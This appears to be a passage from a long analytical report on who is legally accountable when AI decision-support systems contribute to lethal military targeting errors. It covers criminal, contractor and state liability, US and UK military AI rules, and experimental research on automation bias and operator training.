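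Even so, the doctrine is hard to apply to bad recommendations, because it requires a crime by a subordinate. An analyst who makes an honest mistake has committed no crime for the commander to prevent, and software is not a subordinate who could commit one. Repeated errors are different because a commander who knows about the first error can no longer claim an honest mistake, whatever the best legal label for the commander's conduct. Chris Jenks, in the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*, imagines a commander who learns that an AI-enabled weapon and a human crew have each mistaken a school for a command post, and sends both out again. Jenks considers that commander criminally liable once further unlawful attacks are reasonably foreseeable.

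Jenks is less sure about unexpected system behaviour. Designers and buyers decide how much unpredictability to tolerate before the system reaches the commander, who may never learn what level they accepted. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen the behaviour, Jenks expects nobody to be criminally liable for the first accident. The law treats people who work without AI the same way.

### Could a designer be an accomplice?

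Designers rarely plan or decide on attacks, but they can be criminally liable as accomplices. The prosecutor first has to prove that someone committed a crime, so a designer cannot be an accomplice to an honest mistake. The Yugoslavia tribunal generally required that the helper contributed substantially to the crime and knew that the contribution would assist it. The Rome Statute counts supplying the means as assistance, but it is stricter about the helper's purpose, which must be "facilitating" the crime.

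The closest precedent for suppliers is from 1946, when a British military court in Hamburg tried three men whose firm had supplied Zyklon B gas to Auschwitz. The court sentenced the owner, Bruno Tesch, and his deputy to death for supplying the gas when they knew what it was used for. It acquitted the firm's gassing technician, apparently because he had no influence over the supply. An executive who signs a contract may therefore face more legal risk than an engineer who writes the code.

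Suppose a programmer learns that a system is marking rescue workers as militants, knows that the army kills the people the system marks with almost no further checks, and delivers the next version unchanged. If those killings are crimes, the programmer could be an accomplice under the Yugoslavia tribunal's standard. At the ICC, a programmer who only wanted to keep the contract would have a reasonable defence. A programmer who had no idea that the system was marking rescue workers would probably not be liable in either court, however poor the testing was.

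Marta Bo's *Countering* article raises further difficulties. The programmer may have finished work years before the attack, and many other people may have acted in between, so a court would have to ask what the programmer could have foreseen when writing the code. Bo warns that if the model is opaque, it may be impossible to establish what caused the error. Bo also asks whether officials who approve an unlawful weapon could be liable, but does not settle the question.

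Those officials carry out reviews under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. It requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The US is not a party to the treaty but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. It is unclear whether the reviews must include software that only makes recommendations. A program that proposes whom to kill arguably changes an army's method of warfare, but too broad an interpretation would also require lawyers to review maps and binoculars. Perhaps the best test is whether the software's output can determine who or what the army attacks.

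A review might not have helped much anyway. Lawyers would have asked whether Maven could be used lawfully, and it could. They would not have checked one building's entry in a database that another agency maintains and that changes after the review. Gbele's argument avoids this problem because the duty to verify applies to each attack, whether or not the software counts as a weapon.

### The government contractor defence

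Victims' relatives might instead sue the company. In the US they would have to overcome a defence that the Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, survived a crash into the sea off Virginia but drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water, and a jury awarded him $725,000. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect if:

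1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
2. the equipment conformed to them; and
3. the supplier warned the government about dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

The reasoning was that the government should decide the trade-offs in choosing a military design, including between safety and combat effectiveness, and that contractors would pass on the cost if they had to pay for those choices.

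An official can approve the drawings for a hatch, but a machine-learning system may have only a performance target, such as finding 90% of launchers, while the company alone chooses the training data. If the fault lies in those data, a court might find that the government never approved the relevant feature. The defence would be strong, however, if the Pentagon had set the threshold. The conformity condition is also easy to meet when the specification is a percentage, since a system that is right 90% of the time meets it even when it mislabels an occupied apartment block.

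The warning condition is the most useful one for accountability because a company that hides a known flaw loses its protection. But it covers only known dangers, and a company that tests thoroughly has more to disclose than one that doesn't, so suppliers have little reason to look for problems.

Civilians abroad face a further obstacle. After the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, relatives sued the US and the companies that had built the ship's Aegis combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the case, reasoning that in combat nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people US forces attack in authorised military action. Courts have since disagreed about how far contractors share this protection. Still, a family from Minab would have a much weaker case against Palantir than Boyle's father had against the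 helicopter's maker.

### State responsibility

A state can be responsible even when no individual is. Under the articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state commits a wrongful act if conduct attributable to it breaches an international obligation. Nobody has to prove that a particular soldier was at fault unless the obligation itself requires such proof. The Hague Convention of 1907, which the US ratified, makes a state responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces.

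Holding the state responsible deals with much of the problem of many hands. A criminal court has to examine each careless person separately, but their combined conduct can amount to a single failure by the state to verify a target. The army can't avoid responsibility by blaming the software, because its own people chose to use it.

An honest mistake may still be a defence, depending on the obligation. Just Security says that the duty to attack only military objectives is an objective one, but that US practice treats a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target is lawful as enough. On the US view, then, a wholly unavoidable error does not breach the duty, and the state owes nothing.

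A responsible state owes full reparation, but victims have few ways to obtain it. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states consent, and in 2018 the US announced its withdrawal from the treaty that Iran had used to sue it. After Iran sued over the airliner, the US agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million for the victims' families, without admitting legal responsibility. That is more than individual accountability has usually produced, but the court never ruled on what the US had done wrong.

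### How lawyers read the Minab strike

The published legal analyses mostly agree that the strike was unlawful. The base was a fixed target, the school had been separate from it for about a decade, and commercial satellite pictures showed the separation. Just Security considers this hard to reconcile with a duty to do everything feasible. More than 100 US-based experts in international law said in April that the strike probably violated the law of war and could be a war crime if those responsible were reckless. If staff saw what the first missile had hit, the duty to cancel also applied to the later ones.

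Commentators disagree first about criminal liability. According to Just Security, a war crimes charge would probably fail because nobody in the chain appears to have known that the building was a school. Kumar, who works for Human Rights Watch, argues that recklessness may be enough and that investigators should look for it, including in the Pentagon's cuts to its civilian-harm teams. Bo goes furthest, in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026). Bo agrees that failing to take precautions is not itself a war crime, but says that a gross failure can be evidence of intent or recklessness. Bo finds this failure so apparent that it would be hard to argue that the targeting staff did not at least consciously accept the risk.

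All three wrote in the first weeks after the strike, before CNN reported in July that commanders had bypassed warnings about old intelligence. That report strengthens the case for recklessness but does less to prove intent, because an officer can know that a record is old without knowing that the building is a school. Bo's inference seems too quick without evidence about what individual officers saw, but Just Security's conclusion about recklessness would need reconsidering if the CNN account is correct.

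A less ambitious charge, dereliction of duty, may be the most realistic. It falls under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law for American service members. According to Just Security, a prosecutor would have to prove only that the accused had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and neglected it, even through carelessness. That could fit an officer who was required to re-verify old targets and didn't. But "dereliction" is a mild word for contributing to 156 deaths, and the article applies only to people in uniform, so it doesn't cover civilian analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency or engineers at Palantir.

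Platforms of this kind let planners choose which datasets to use, and can flag old data and prompt more checks. Bo also argues that configuring these functions badly would itself breach the duty to take precautions. This may be the clearest way for an integrator to break the law of attack, at least if the integrator is a military office preparing for a particular campaign.

### Kunduz and Kabul

American forces made two notorious errors without any known AI recommendation, and no one faced criminal charges for either, so AI is not to blame for the lack of prosecutions.

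In October 2015 an American gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew meant to attack a building about 400 metres away that the Taliban had seized. According to the military's investigation, the aircraft had left early without the usual briefing or a list of protected sites, and its communications equipment then failed. When the target's coordinates led to an open field, the crew chose a large building nearby that matched a spoken description. Shortly before firing, they sent its coordinates to headquarters, which had the list of protected sites. Nobody there noticed that the coordinates belonged to the hospital.

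The investigators found that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict. Sixteen people received administrative punishments such as reprimands or removal from command. Kumar quotes the military's explanation that the label "war crimes" is "typically reserved for intentional acts".

The Kabul drone strike of August 2021 had even milder consequences. For about eight hours, American forces followed a white Toyota they believed was carrying explosives for Islamic State. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation and had been loading water containers. The Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, blamed errors in execution, confirmation bias and poor communication. He found that a child was visible on video two minutes before the launch, though easy to miss in real time, and concluded that nobody had broken the law. In December the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin,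 accepted his commanders' advice to punish no one.

In both strikes, as later at Minab, several people missed information that somebody had. Criminal law was already lenient about such errors before software began to recommend targets. Kunduz did at least lead to reprimands and, within seven months, a published investigation. Army investigators are handling Minab under a similar procedure, a fact-finding inquiry ordered by a commander. Kumar points out, however, that such inquiries have tended to examine whether troops followed their rules of engagement rather than whether they committed war crimes.

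### What military rules add

Internal military rules can require more than criminal law does, and can explicitly cover designers. In 2020 the Pentagon adopted principles that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They cover AI in general, including decision-support systems. Traceable means that methods and data sources can be audited, and governable means that people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

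The Department of Defense's adopted "responsible" principle, restated in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), makes the department's personnel responsible for the development, deployment and use of AI systems. They must exercise judgement and care, but the principle does not expressly make anyone responsible for outcomes. An advisory board's earlier version did, stating that human beings remain responsible for the "development, deployment, use, and outcomes" of AI systems. Jenks quotes that version and worries that it implies there will be a guilty person for every accident.

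The principles' standing is now uncertain. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026) issued a strategy for an "AI-first" force. Its passage on responsible AI mostly concerns avoiding models with ideological tuning and removing vendors' limits on lawful military use. The strategy also required the services to deliver catalogues of their data sources within 30 days, a deadline that fell before the Minab strike. A catalogue might have shown that the tool holding the 2019 note existed, but not that the note contradicted the official database.

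The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, does not mention the 2020 principles. It requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable. Its accountability section makes commanders answerable for meeting obligations on free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and Americans' civil liberties, but does not cover foreign civilians or targeting errors. The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can disable or materially change a system without the government's knowledge and approval. This is understandable in wartime, but a designer who discovers a dangerous fault then needs the government's permission to fix it. A designer who asks and is refused should bear less of the blame.

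*Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, better known as Directive 3000.09, contains the most detailed American rules. The January 2023 text requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, realistic testing, and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that operators and commanders must also be trained to understand the system's capabilities and limitations in realistic conditions. People who authorise or operate the weapons must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. The design duties formally fall on the military departments, so a company has to meet them only if its contract requires it.

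These rules probably do not apply to Maven, though they would suit it well. The directive excludes "systems that are not weapon systems". Its glossary does count a weapon as semi-autonomous if it suggests potential targets to an operator, which would cover a Patriot battery. A separate program that sends a target list to many different weapons is harder to fit under that definition. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* says that people still apply the directive to the drone or munition, and proposes that it also cover the software that commands them. That change would still leave out most decision-support systems, because the proposed definition covers only software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

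A House committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would close the gap. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the bill would require guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, including target development. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called this a "big change". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* described the path to final passage as uncertain. NSPM-11 also ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September 2026, which may change what the directive covers.

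Britain's rules avoid this problem of scope. JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, covers AI throughout the ministry and at every stage from planning to disposal. It requires teams to assess ethical risks and organisations to appoint senior officers for responsible AI. It also implements the ministry's 2022 principles, which require that human responsibility be clearly established and that designers build in ways for the relevant people to understand a system's outputs.

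| Rules | Operators and commanders | Designers | Software that only recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| US principles (2020) | Judgement and care | Auditable methods, testing, a way to switch off | Covered, but the principles' standing is uncertain |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023 text) | Appropriate care, training, compliance with the law of war | Clear interfaces, realistic testing, auditable data | Probably not covered unless part of a weapon |
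| JSP 936 (2024) | Clear human responsibility, understanding of outputs | Ethical risk assessment, understandable design | Covered |

On paper, the British document best fits a system like the one in the launcher example, because someone should be able to name the officer responsible for it before anything goes wrong. But it is an internal policy that the ministry applies to itself. The American memorandum states that it creates no right enforceable against the government, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* observes that the memorandum places accountability in the military chain of command instead of with external regulators. A resident of the apartment block could not invoke any of these rules in court, and would depend on the army to enforce them against its own officers and suppliers.

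## Do people question the machine's advice?

Military law and rules mostly assume that whoever approves a recommendation has judged it first. Researchers can test this assumption by making the advice wrong on purpose and seeing whether anyone notices. A person who is judging the advice should accept it more often when it is sound than when it is unsound. Someone who rejects everything fails this test as badly as someone who accepts everything, although rejecting advice may look more like independent judgment.

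Operators may feel less responsible for a strike because a machine recommended it, and other people may blame them less for it. Both effects are easy to confuse with following bad advice, but either can happen when the advice was good, and an operator can follow bad advice while feeling fully responsible.

### Random advice about whom to kill

The most alarming results come from *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). They ran a simulated drone mission with 135 undergraduates in a laboratory and then with 423 American adults online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each. Every photograph carried a symbol for enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which one it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with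 their answer. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

The robot's opinions were random. It had told participants that it could process such images but could make mistakes. Nobody told them during the task whether they or the robot had been right. The researchers showed participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike to make them take the decisions seriously.

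| | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Changed it when the robot agreed | 1% | 2% |
| Went against their first identification when deciding whether to fire, after the robot disagreed | 62% | 67% |
| First identifications that were correct | 72% | 65% |
| Final identifications that were correct, after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

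After the machine disagreed with them, people in the online group made final decisions that were less accurate than chance. The robot's appearance made little difference, as people deferred to an animated humanoid 68% of the time and to a machine that showed its opinion in a text box 65% of the time. They were somewhat more willing to change "enemy" to "civilian" than the reverse, so they did not treat the two mistakes as equal.

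However, changing one's mind could be reasonable, since it generally makes sense to defer to an adviser who is more accurate than oneself. Suppose a participant is right 72% of the time and believes that the robot is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. When they disagree, either the robot is right and the participant wrong (0.9 × 0.28 = 0.252) or the reverse (0.1 × 0.72 = 0.072). The robot is then right in about 78% of disagreements, so the participant should accept its answer. If the robot is only guessing, it is right in just 28% of disagreements, and the participant should keep their original answer.

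The participants' mistake was therefore to assume that the robot was competent. On a five-point scale, the online group rated its ability at this task 3.8 and their own 2.9, though they had seen no evidence that the robot could do it. An officer with a new targeting system could easily make the same assumption, particularly if the maker advertises a high success rate.

The experiments tested memory, and participants had nothing to check the robot's opinion against once the symbol had disappeared. Holbrook and colleagues say the task wasn't meant to model how armed forces identify targets. There was no human adviser for comparison, so the results can't show whether people defer to machines in particular or to any partner who sounds sure. The results are still evidence against the idea that high stakes alone make people sceptical.

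### What knowledge of AI changes

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, using the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person had ten rounds with 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, which participants could check for themselves, and they could change their answer. The researchers varied at random whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in training, and whether it was right.

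Participants switched their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Right and wrong advice were equally common, so the adviser would have disagreed with them about half the time. If almost nobody switched after the adviser agreed, participants switched in roughly 46% of disagreements, which is high but lower than in the drone experiments.

As knowledge of AI increased, people became more likely to switch after an algorithm's advice, then less likely. The researchers measured this knowledge with an index that combined factual knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance of switching was 20% for people at the bottom of the index, 25% nearer the middle and 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. On this account, a short introduction to AI could make an operator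 more trusting than no introduction.

These differences are modest, and the top of the curve depends on few people, since only 25 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly. Switching was also not always a mistake, because half of the advice was right. A result in the paper's appendix is more relevant to the quality of judgement. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a wrong answer, rather than replacing a right one, rose from about half to nearly 70% as their AI background increased. This suggests that people who knew more about AI were better at telling good advice from bad, although they may have differed from others in many other ways.

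### Future officers do better

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the aircraft experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The cadets were harder to mislead than the public. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer by eye, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages cover all the easier rounds with an algorithm's advice, including those in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% and 18%, based on a statistical model that adjusts for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI.

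It is harder to say why the cadets differed from the public. In practice, the cadets got 77% correct and the public got 52%, which is barely above guessing. The model adjusts for this, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The public sample came from nine countries and took part in 2022, before the latest chatbots were in wide use. West Point also selects its students. Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' military and AI education probably helped, but say they can't prove it.

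The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, whereas the description made little difference to the young people in the comparison group. The paper treats this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Trusting a tested adviser more would be sensible in real life, but here the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other one. The cadets were responding to a label they couldn't check, and a supplier with a misleading test report could presumably influence them in the same way.

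### Do people also refuse good advice?

Rejecting good machine advice, or *algorithm aversion*, can be as deadly as accepting bad advice. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. More precisely, the system recorded a climbing aircraft sending a civilian code, while crew members reported a descending military one. In either version, the crew would have done better to rely on the machine's data.

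According to the West Point paper, cadets rejected correct advice 44.4% of the time and the public 45.1%, which would make aversion far more common than automation bias. But this measure seems flawed. The cadets' percentage is out of 516 rounds. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and an algorithm was the adviser in 44% of them, so it would have given advice in about 519 rounds. The 516 must therefore include rounds in which the algorithm agreed with the cadet's first answer. The paper counts advice as followed only if the person switched, so a cadet who was right from the start and kept the same answer after the algorithm agreed would count as rejecting good advice. The true rate of refusal could be higher or lower than 44%, and the comparison with automation bias is unreliable.

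Better evidence of reluctance comes from Israel. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, used a replica of a real targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Its abstract, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when the expected collateral damage was high. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) explains that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, but that the gap disappeared when they received more detailed information.

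This is the largest of the studies with military participants, and its participants are probably the closest to the people who approve real strikes. It undermines the common assumption that soldiers will inevitably defer to a computer. But it compares responses to two sources of advice and does not measure whether participants made the right decision. Soldiers could approve too many strikes on the advice of either source and still approve fewer on the machine's. Their greater caution about the machine might also have been justified.

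The result also seems to conflict with the Israeli officers' accounts of approving names from Lavender in about 20 seconds each. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the Washington Post, think the early accounts of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. The result and the accounts could also both be true, since a survey participant considers a few strikes without a commander demanding more targets, while an analyst in a war may face hundreds of names. Shereshevsky says the experiment is a single study with clear limitations and should be treated with caution.

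Shereshevsky is more worried about the number of targets. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armies have often held back because they couldn't find or process more. If software proposes 50 lawful targets a day where people used to find 100 a year, officers could judge every proposal carefully and still approve far more destruction than before. This could happen without anyone deciding that the army should attack so much. Careful approval of each strike therefore guarantees little about the campaign as a whole, though Shereshevsky presents this as a theoretical argument rather than an experimental finding.

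Senior American officers also seem to be selective in what they trust. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. In this conjoint experiment, the officers judged hypothetical systems whose features varied at random, so that Lushenko could estimate each feature's effect. Their trust in AI for strategic decisions depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations. Brookings' *Trust but verify* describes a study in which Lushenko used a similar method to test how nine attributes of military AI affect service members' willingness to work with it.

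These surveys measure what officers say about hypothetical systems, not whether they would catch a real system's mistake. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warned that officers may approve systems they do not trust. An officer's approval therefore doesn't show that the officer trusts the software.

### Advice about a moral choice

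*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (Salatino, Caspar and colleagues, 2025) examined AI advice on moral dilemmas, which, unlike aircraft identification, may have no right answer. Military cadets played drone operators and decided whether to attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk of collateral damage. They did this without AI, with an AI that leaned towards attacking, and with one that leaned towards caution. The AI's advice influenced their choices in the morally difficult cases.

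An aggressive AI of this kind resembles a scoring program that puts a low weight *w* on each civilian death. If operators' choices shift towards what the system favours, the designer who sets *w* influences both the recommendation and the judgement of the operator who is supposed to check it. The operator is then a weaker safeguard against a badly chosen weight than one would expect from the formal procedure.

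An adviser's influence could fade or grow once people know the adviser well. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked for three months in a simulated command centre, 41 with a robot assistant and 21 with a human one. The cadets then faced a wartime dilemma with five options. They could sacrifice all the soldiers to save all the civilians, losing about 6 million lives; sacrifice all the civilians, losing about 4 million; or choose one of three compromises.

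Each cadet chose first without advice. The assistant then recommended minimising total deaths, and 30 of the 62 changed their answers. Next it gave the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 changed again. About two-thirds of all the cadets ended with their original answers. Most of the others had become more protective of civilians, and only one had become less protective.

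The robot persuaded 20 of its 41 cadets and the human assistant 10 of 21, almost the same proportion. With groups this small, though, the true rates could differ by about 25 percentage points either way. All the cadets also received the two recommendations in the same order. Cadets who changed their minds a second time may have been following the assistant again, or they may have welcomed a reason to return to their own values.

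In their written explanations, some cadets in the robot group rejected the robot's moral authority outright, and one wrote "I do not trust the morals of a computer". Across both groups, no more than 8% of the explanations said that the cadet was simply following the assistant. Most cited the number of deaths, the innocence of civilians or the duty of soldiers to accept risk. Yet about half of the cadets had shifted their position when the assistant first gave its view. If an inquiry asked officers whether the software had influenced them, they might therefore give sincere moral reasons that reveal little about where those reasons came from.

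When the same cadets move one way and then the other within a single exercise, their final approval is hard to treat as strong independent support for the recommendation. This doesn't show that they judged badly, because advice can remind people of something they had neglected, and changing their minds is then a good response.

### Feeling responsible and being blamed

Salatino and colleagues also found that the cadets reported feeling less responsible for their decisions when they worked with either AI, cautious or aggressive. This suggests that having an adviser may be enough to reduce how responsible people feel, whatever the adviser recommends.

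An indirect measure of the cadets' sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects, gave a different result. Psychologists often ask people to estimate the time between an action and its result, because the interval tends to seem shorter when people feel that they caused the result. By this measure, the cadets' sense of agency was stronger in the morally difficult cases. So a person can apparently feel in control of a grave decision and still report less responsibility for it when a machine has advised them, a difference that a questionnaire alone would not show.

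People may even look for this relief. In a non-military experiment reported in *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, participants decided how much money to transfer to someone else and could involve an AI in the decision. Those who used the AI transferred significantly less. People with more generous dispositions were the most likely to use it, perhaps because acting selfishly troubles them more. Keeping money is very different from ordering a strike, but the result suggests that conscientious officers could also be tempted to seek this relief.

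When people feel less responsible, others may not blame them any less. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* surveyed people in the United States, Japan and Germany about a military case and found that they blamed a team of a human and a robot about as much as a team of two humans. Respondents also assigned a good deal of moral responsibility to AI systems themselves, which most philosophers would consider a mistake. *AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2017) reported earlier surveys about whether to strike a terrorist compound when the strike might kill a child. In these, 72% of respondents were comfortable making moral judgements about an AI that faced this choice, and 51% about an autonomous drone.

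These surveys do not establish how much blame the human operator would receive. If the public blames the whole team as much as before but assigns some of that blame to the machine, the people in the team may receive less. Survey answers are also a poor guide to what a court or an army would do. Still, operators who expect the software to shield them from blame could be badly mistaken. If they felt less responsible but the public blamed them as much as before, they would have less motive to check the advice and would suffer just as much if it were wrong.

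### From experiments to war

The West Point results are a good reason not to apply the drone experiments' findings directly to trained soldiers. Students and online volunteers have no professional duty to get the answer right, and many have probably never thought about distinguishing combatants from civilians. But the West Point cadets weren't experienced officers either. They were about 23 on average and had not yet taken up their first posts.

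Some conditions in war would probably make people less critical than they were in these experiments. The advice in the aircraft and drone experiments was wrong half the time, whereas a system deployed in war may be wrong only occasionally. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. An analyst who has seen 200 correct labels in a row has little reason to examine the next one, even if it mislabels an apartment block.

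Whether people question a machine's advice also depends on their orders. The Patriot crews of 2003 had extensive professional training, but part of it taught them to trust the system. Experiments on individuals leave out such instructions, along with quotas and superiors who want an answer. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an army instructs people in its procedures to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation is at fault for the resulting errors, rather than a biased operator.

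Other conditions would help real operators question a system's advice. When they have time, they can ask colleagues, look at other sensors and learn the system's weaknesses over months. They may also have seen what happens when a strike goes wrong. Language models could help or hinder this questioning. The advice in these experiments was mostly brief, while an analyst can question a language model at length, and might discover a weak argument or simply hear a more persuasive version of it.

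The aircraft experiments also tested only mistakes of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice. They could not test mistakes of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alert. Mistakes of omission may be harder to avoid because there is no recommendation to question. The warning to residents that was missing from the launcher list is an example.

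## Does it help to train operators in how the system handles moral dilemmas?

An operator probably will not notice that the launcher list contains no warning to the residents unless they know that the system never proposes warnings. Training could teach them this. Under the proposal, operators would learn which values and thresholds a system applies, where it is not competent, and when to refuse its advice before they use it in real operations.

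A general course on AI teaches that data can be biased. Under this proposal, the operator would also learn that this system weighs each expected civilian death at 10 points against 100 for the launcher.

### What the operator would need to know

At 10 points per death, an immediate strike on the launcher outranks waiting only if the system expects it to kill fewer than 4 people. Suppose the screen shows an estimate of 3 deaths and ranks "strike now" first. One more expected death would tie the two options. A trained operator would see how fragile the ranking is and ask for a recent picture of the building, while an untrained operator would have no particular reason to ask.

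Forecasts work the same way. If an immediate strike would kill 6 people on average, waiting is still the better option as long as the chance of destroying the launcher 40 minutes later is above 40%. The system estimates that chance at 60%, but the operator should know that this estimate, and so the advice to wait, depends on the system's weakest part, its forecast of what the launcher's crew will do.

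A targeting system's calculations leave out some moral considerations. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, mention "naked soldier" cases, in which a lawful target is bathing or enjoying the sunshine. A system may identify the soldier correctly but miss everything that would make a person hesitate to attack. Nobody can list all such factors in advance, so operators would have to learn what kinds of factors the system leaves out.

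Operators need rules, agreed by the unit beforehand, for when to refuse the system's advice. An operator might set the ranking aside whenever the record of residents is more than a month old, or whenever a small error in the estimates would reverse the order. The commander would then receive the facts without the ranking and use them to decide whether to strike.

A trained operator can tell the commander that the system recommends waiting because of the weight it gives the residents, and that any weight below 6 would reverse the recommendation. The commander can then accept or reject a trade-off that would otherwise stay hidden. Training can't settle a true dilemma, though, and an operator who thinks the weight should be 20 has no authority to change it.

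### Practice with a machine that fails

The classic experiments on training taught people about a machine's mistakes, not its values, so they test only part of the proposal. *Automation*, a report for NASA by Skitka, describes an experiment in which 144 students flew a simulated aircraft, alone or in pairs, with help from an automated monitoring aid. The students knew that their gauges were always right and that the aid could be wrong. The aid gave six wrong instructions and failed to announce six events. The experimenters told some students that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, and told others that they must. A third group learned that people using such aids tend to follow wrong instructions and miss events the aid misses, and learned how to avoid both errors.

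In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested training through experience rather than lessons. Their 24 participants ran a simulated industrial process with a system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, alarms failed to sound for some participants, while the others were only told that failures might occur.

| Training | Wrong advice followed | Events missed because the aid missed them |
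|---|---|---|
| Told they could check (Skitka) | 3.84 of 6 | No significant difference between Skitka's groups (average 1.85 of 6) |
| Told they must check (Skitka) | 3.31 of 6 | As above |
| Taught about the two errors (Skitka) | 2.59 of 6 | As above |
| Experienced missed alarms (Bahner and colleagues) | No effect | Fewer than in the group that was only informed |

In Skitka's experiment, only the lesson about the two errors made a significant difference. Adding a second crew member or showing the word "Verify" beside every instruction didn't help. Even the students who had the lesson followed 43% of the wrong instructions, although the correct information was on their screens.

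Training reduced opposite errors in the two experiments. Skitka's lesson made students less likely to follow wrong instructions but no better at noticing events the aid had missed. Bahner's trainees got better at catching missed alarms but went on accepting wrong diagnoses. Bahner's experiment had only 24 participants, so it could have missed a modest improvement in rejecting wrong diagnoses. In a companion experiment of the same size, trainees who had experienced failures checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, though not completely. Still, people seem to learn about the particular failure they have met rather than becoming sceptical in general.

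An operator who has practised spotting mislabelled lorries may still trust an outdated record of residents. Instructors would therefore need to plant each kind of fault they want operators to catch, including moral ones. In one exercise, all the facts could be correct, but the system could rank its recommendations using a weight that no commander had approved.

Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Skitka's result is compatible with this because it was a reduction, not complete prevention. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* recommends standards for how well users must understand a system, but notes that interfaces contribute to bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. An army that counts on trained operators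 to catch most errors is probably expecting too much.

### Telling people that they will have to answer for it

A cheaper remedy would be to tell operators that they will have to account for their decisions. In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported that students who had to account for their overall performance or their accuracy made fewer errors with an automated aid. But in an earlier experiment with professional pilots, described in *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they *felt* accountable did check the automation more. Feeling accountable may have made them more careful, or careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable.

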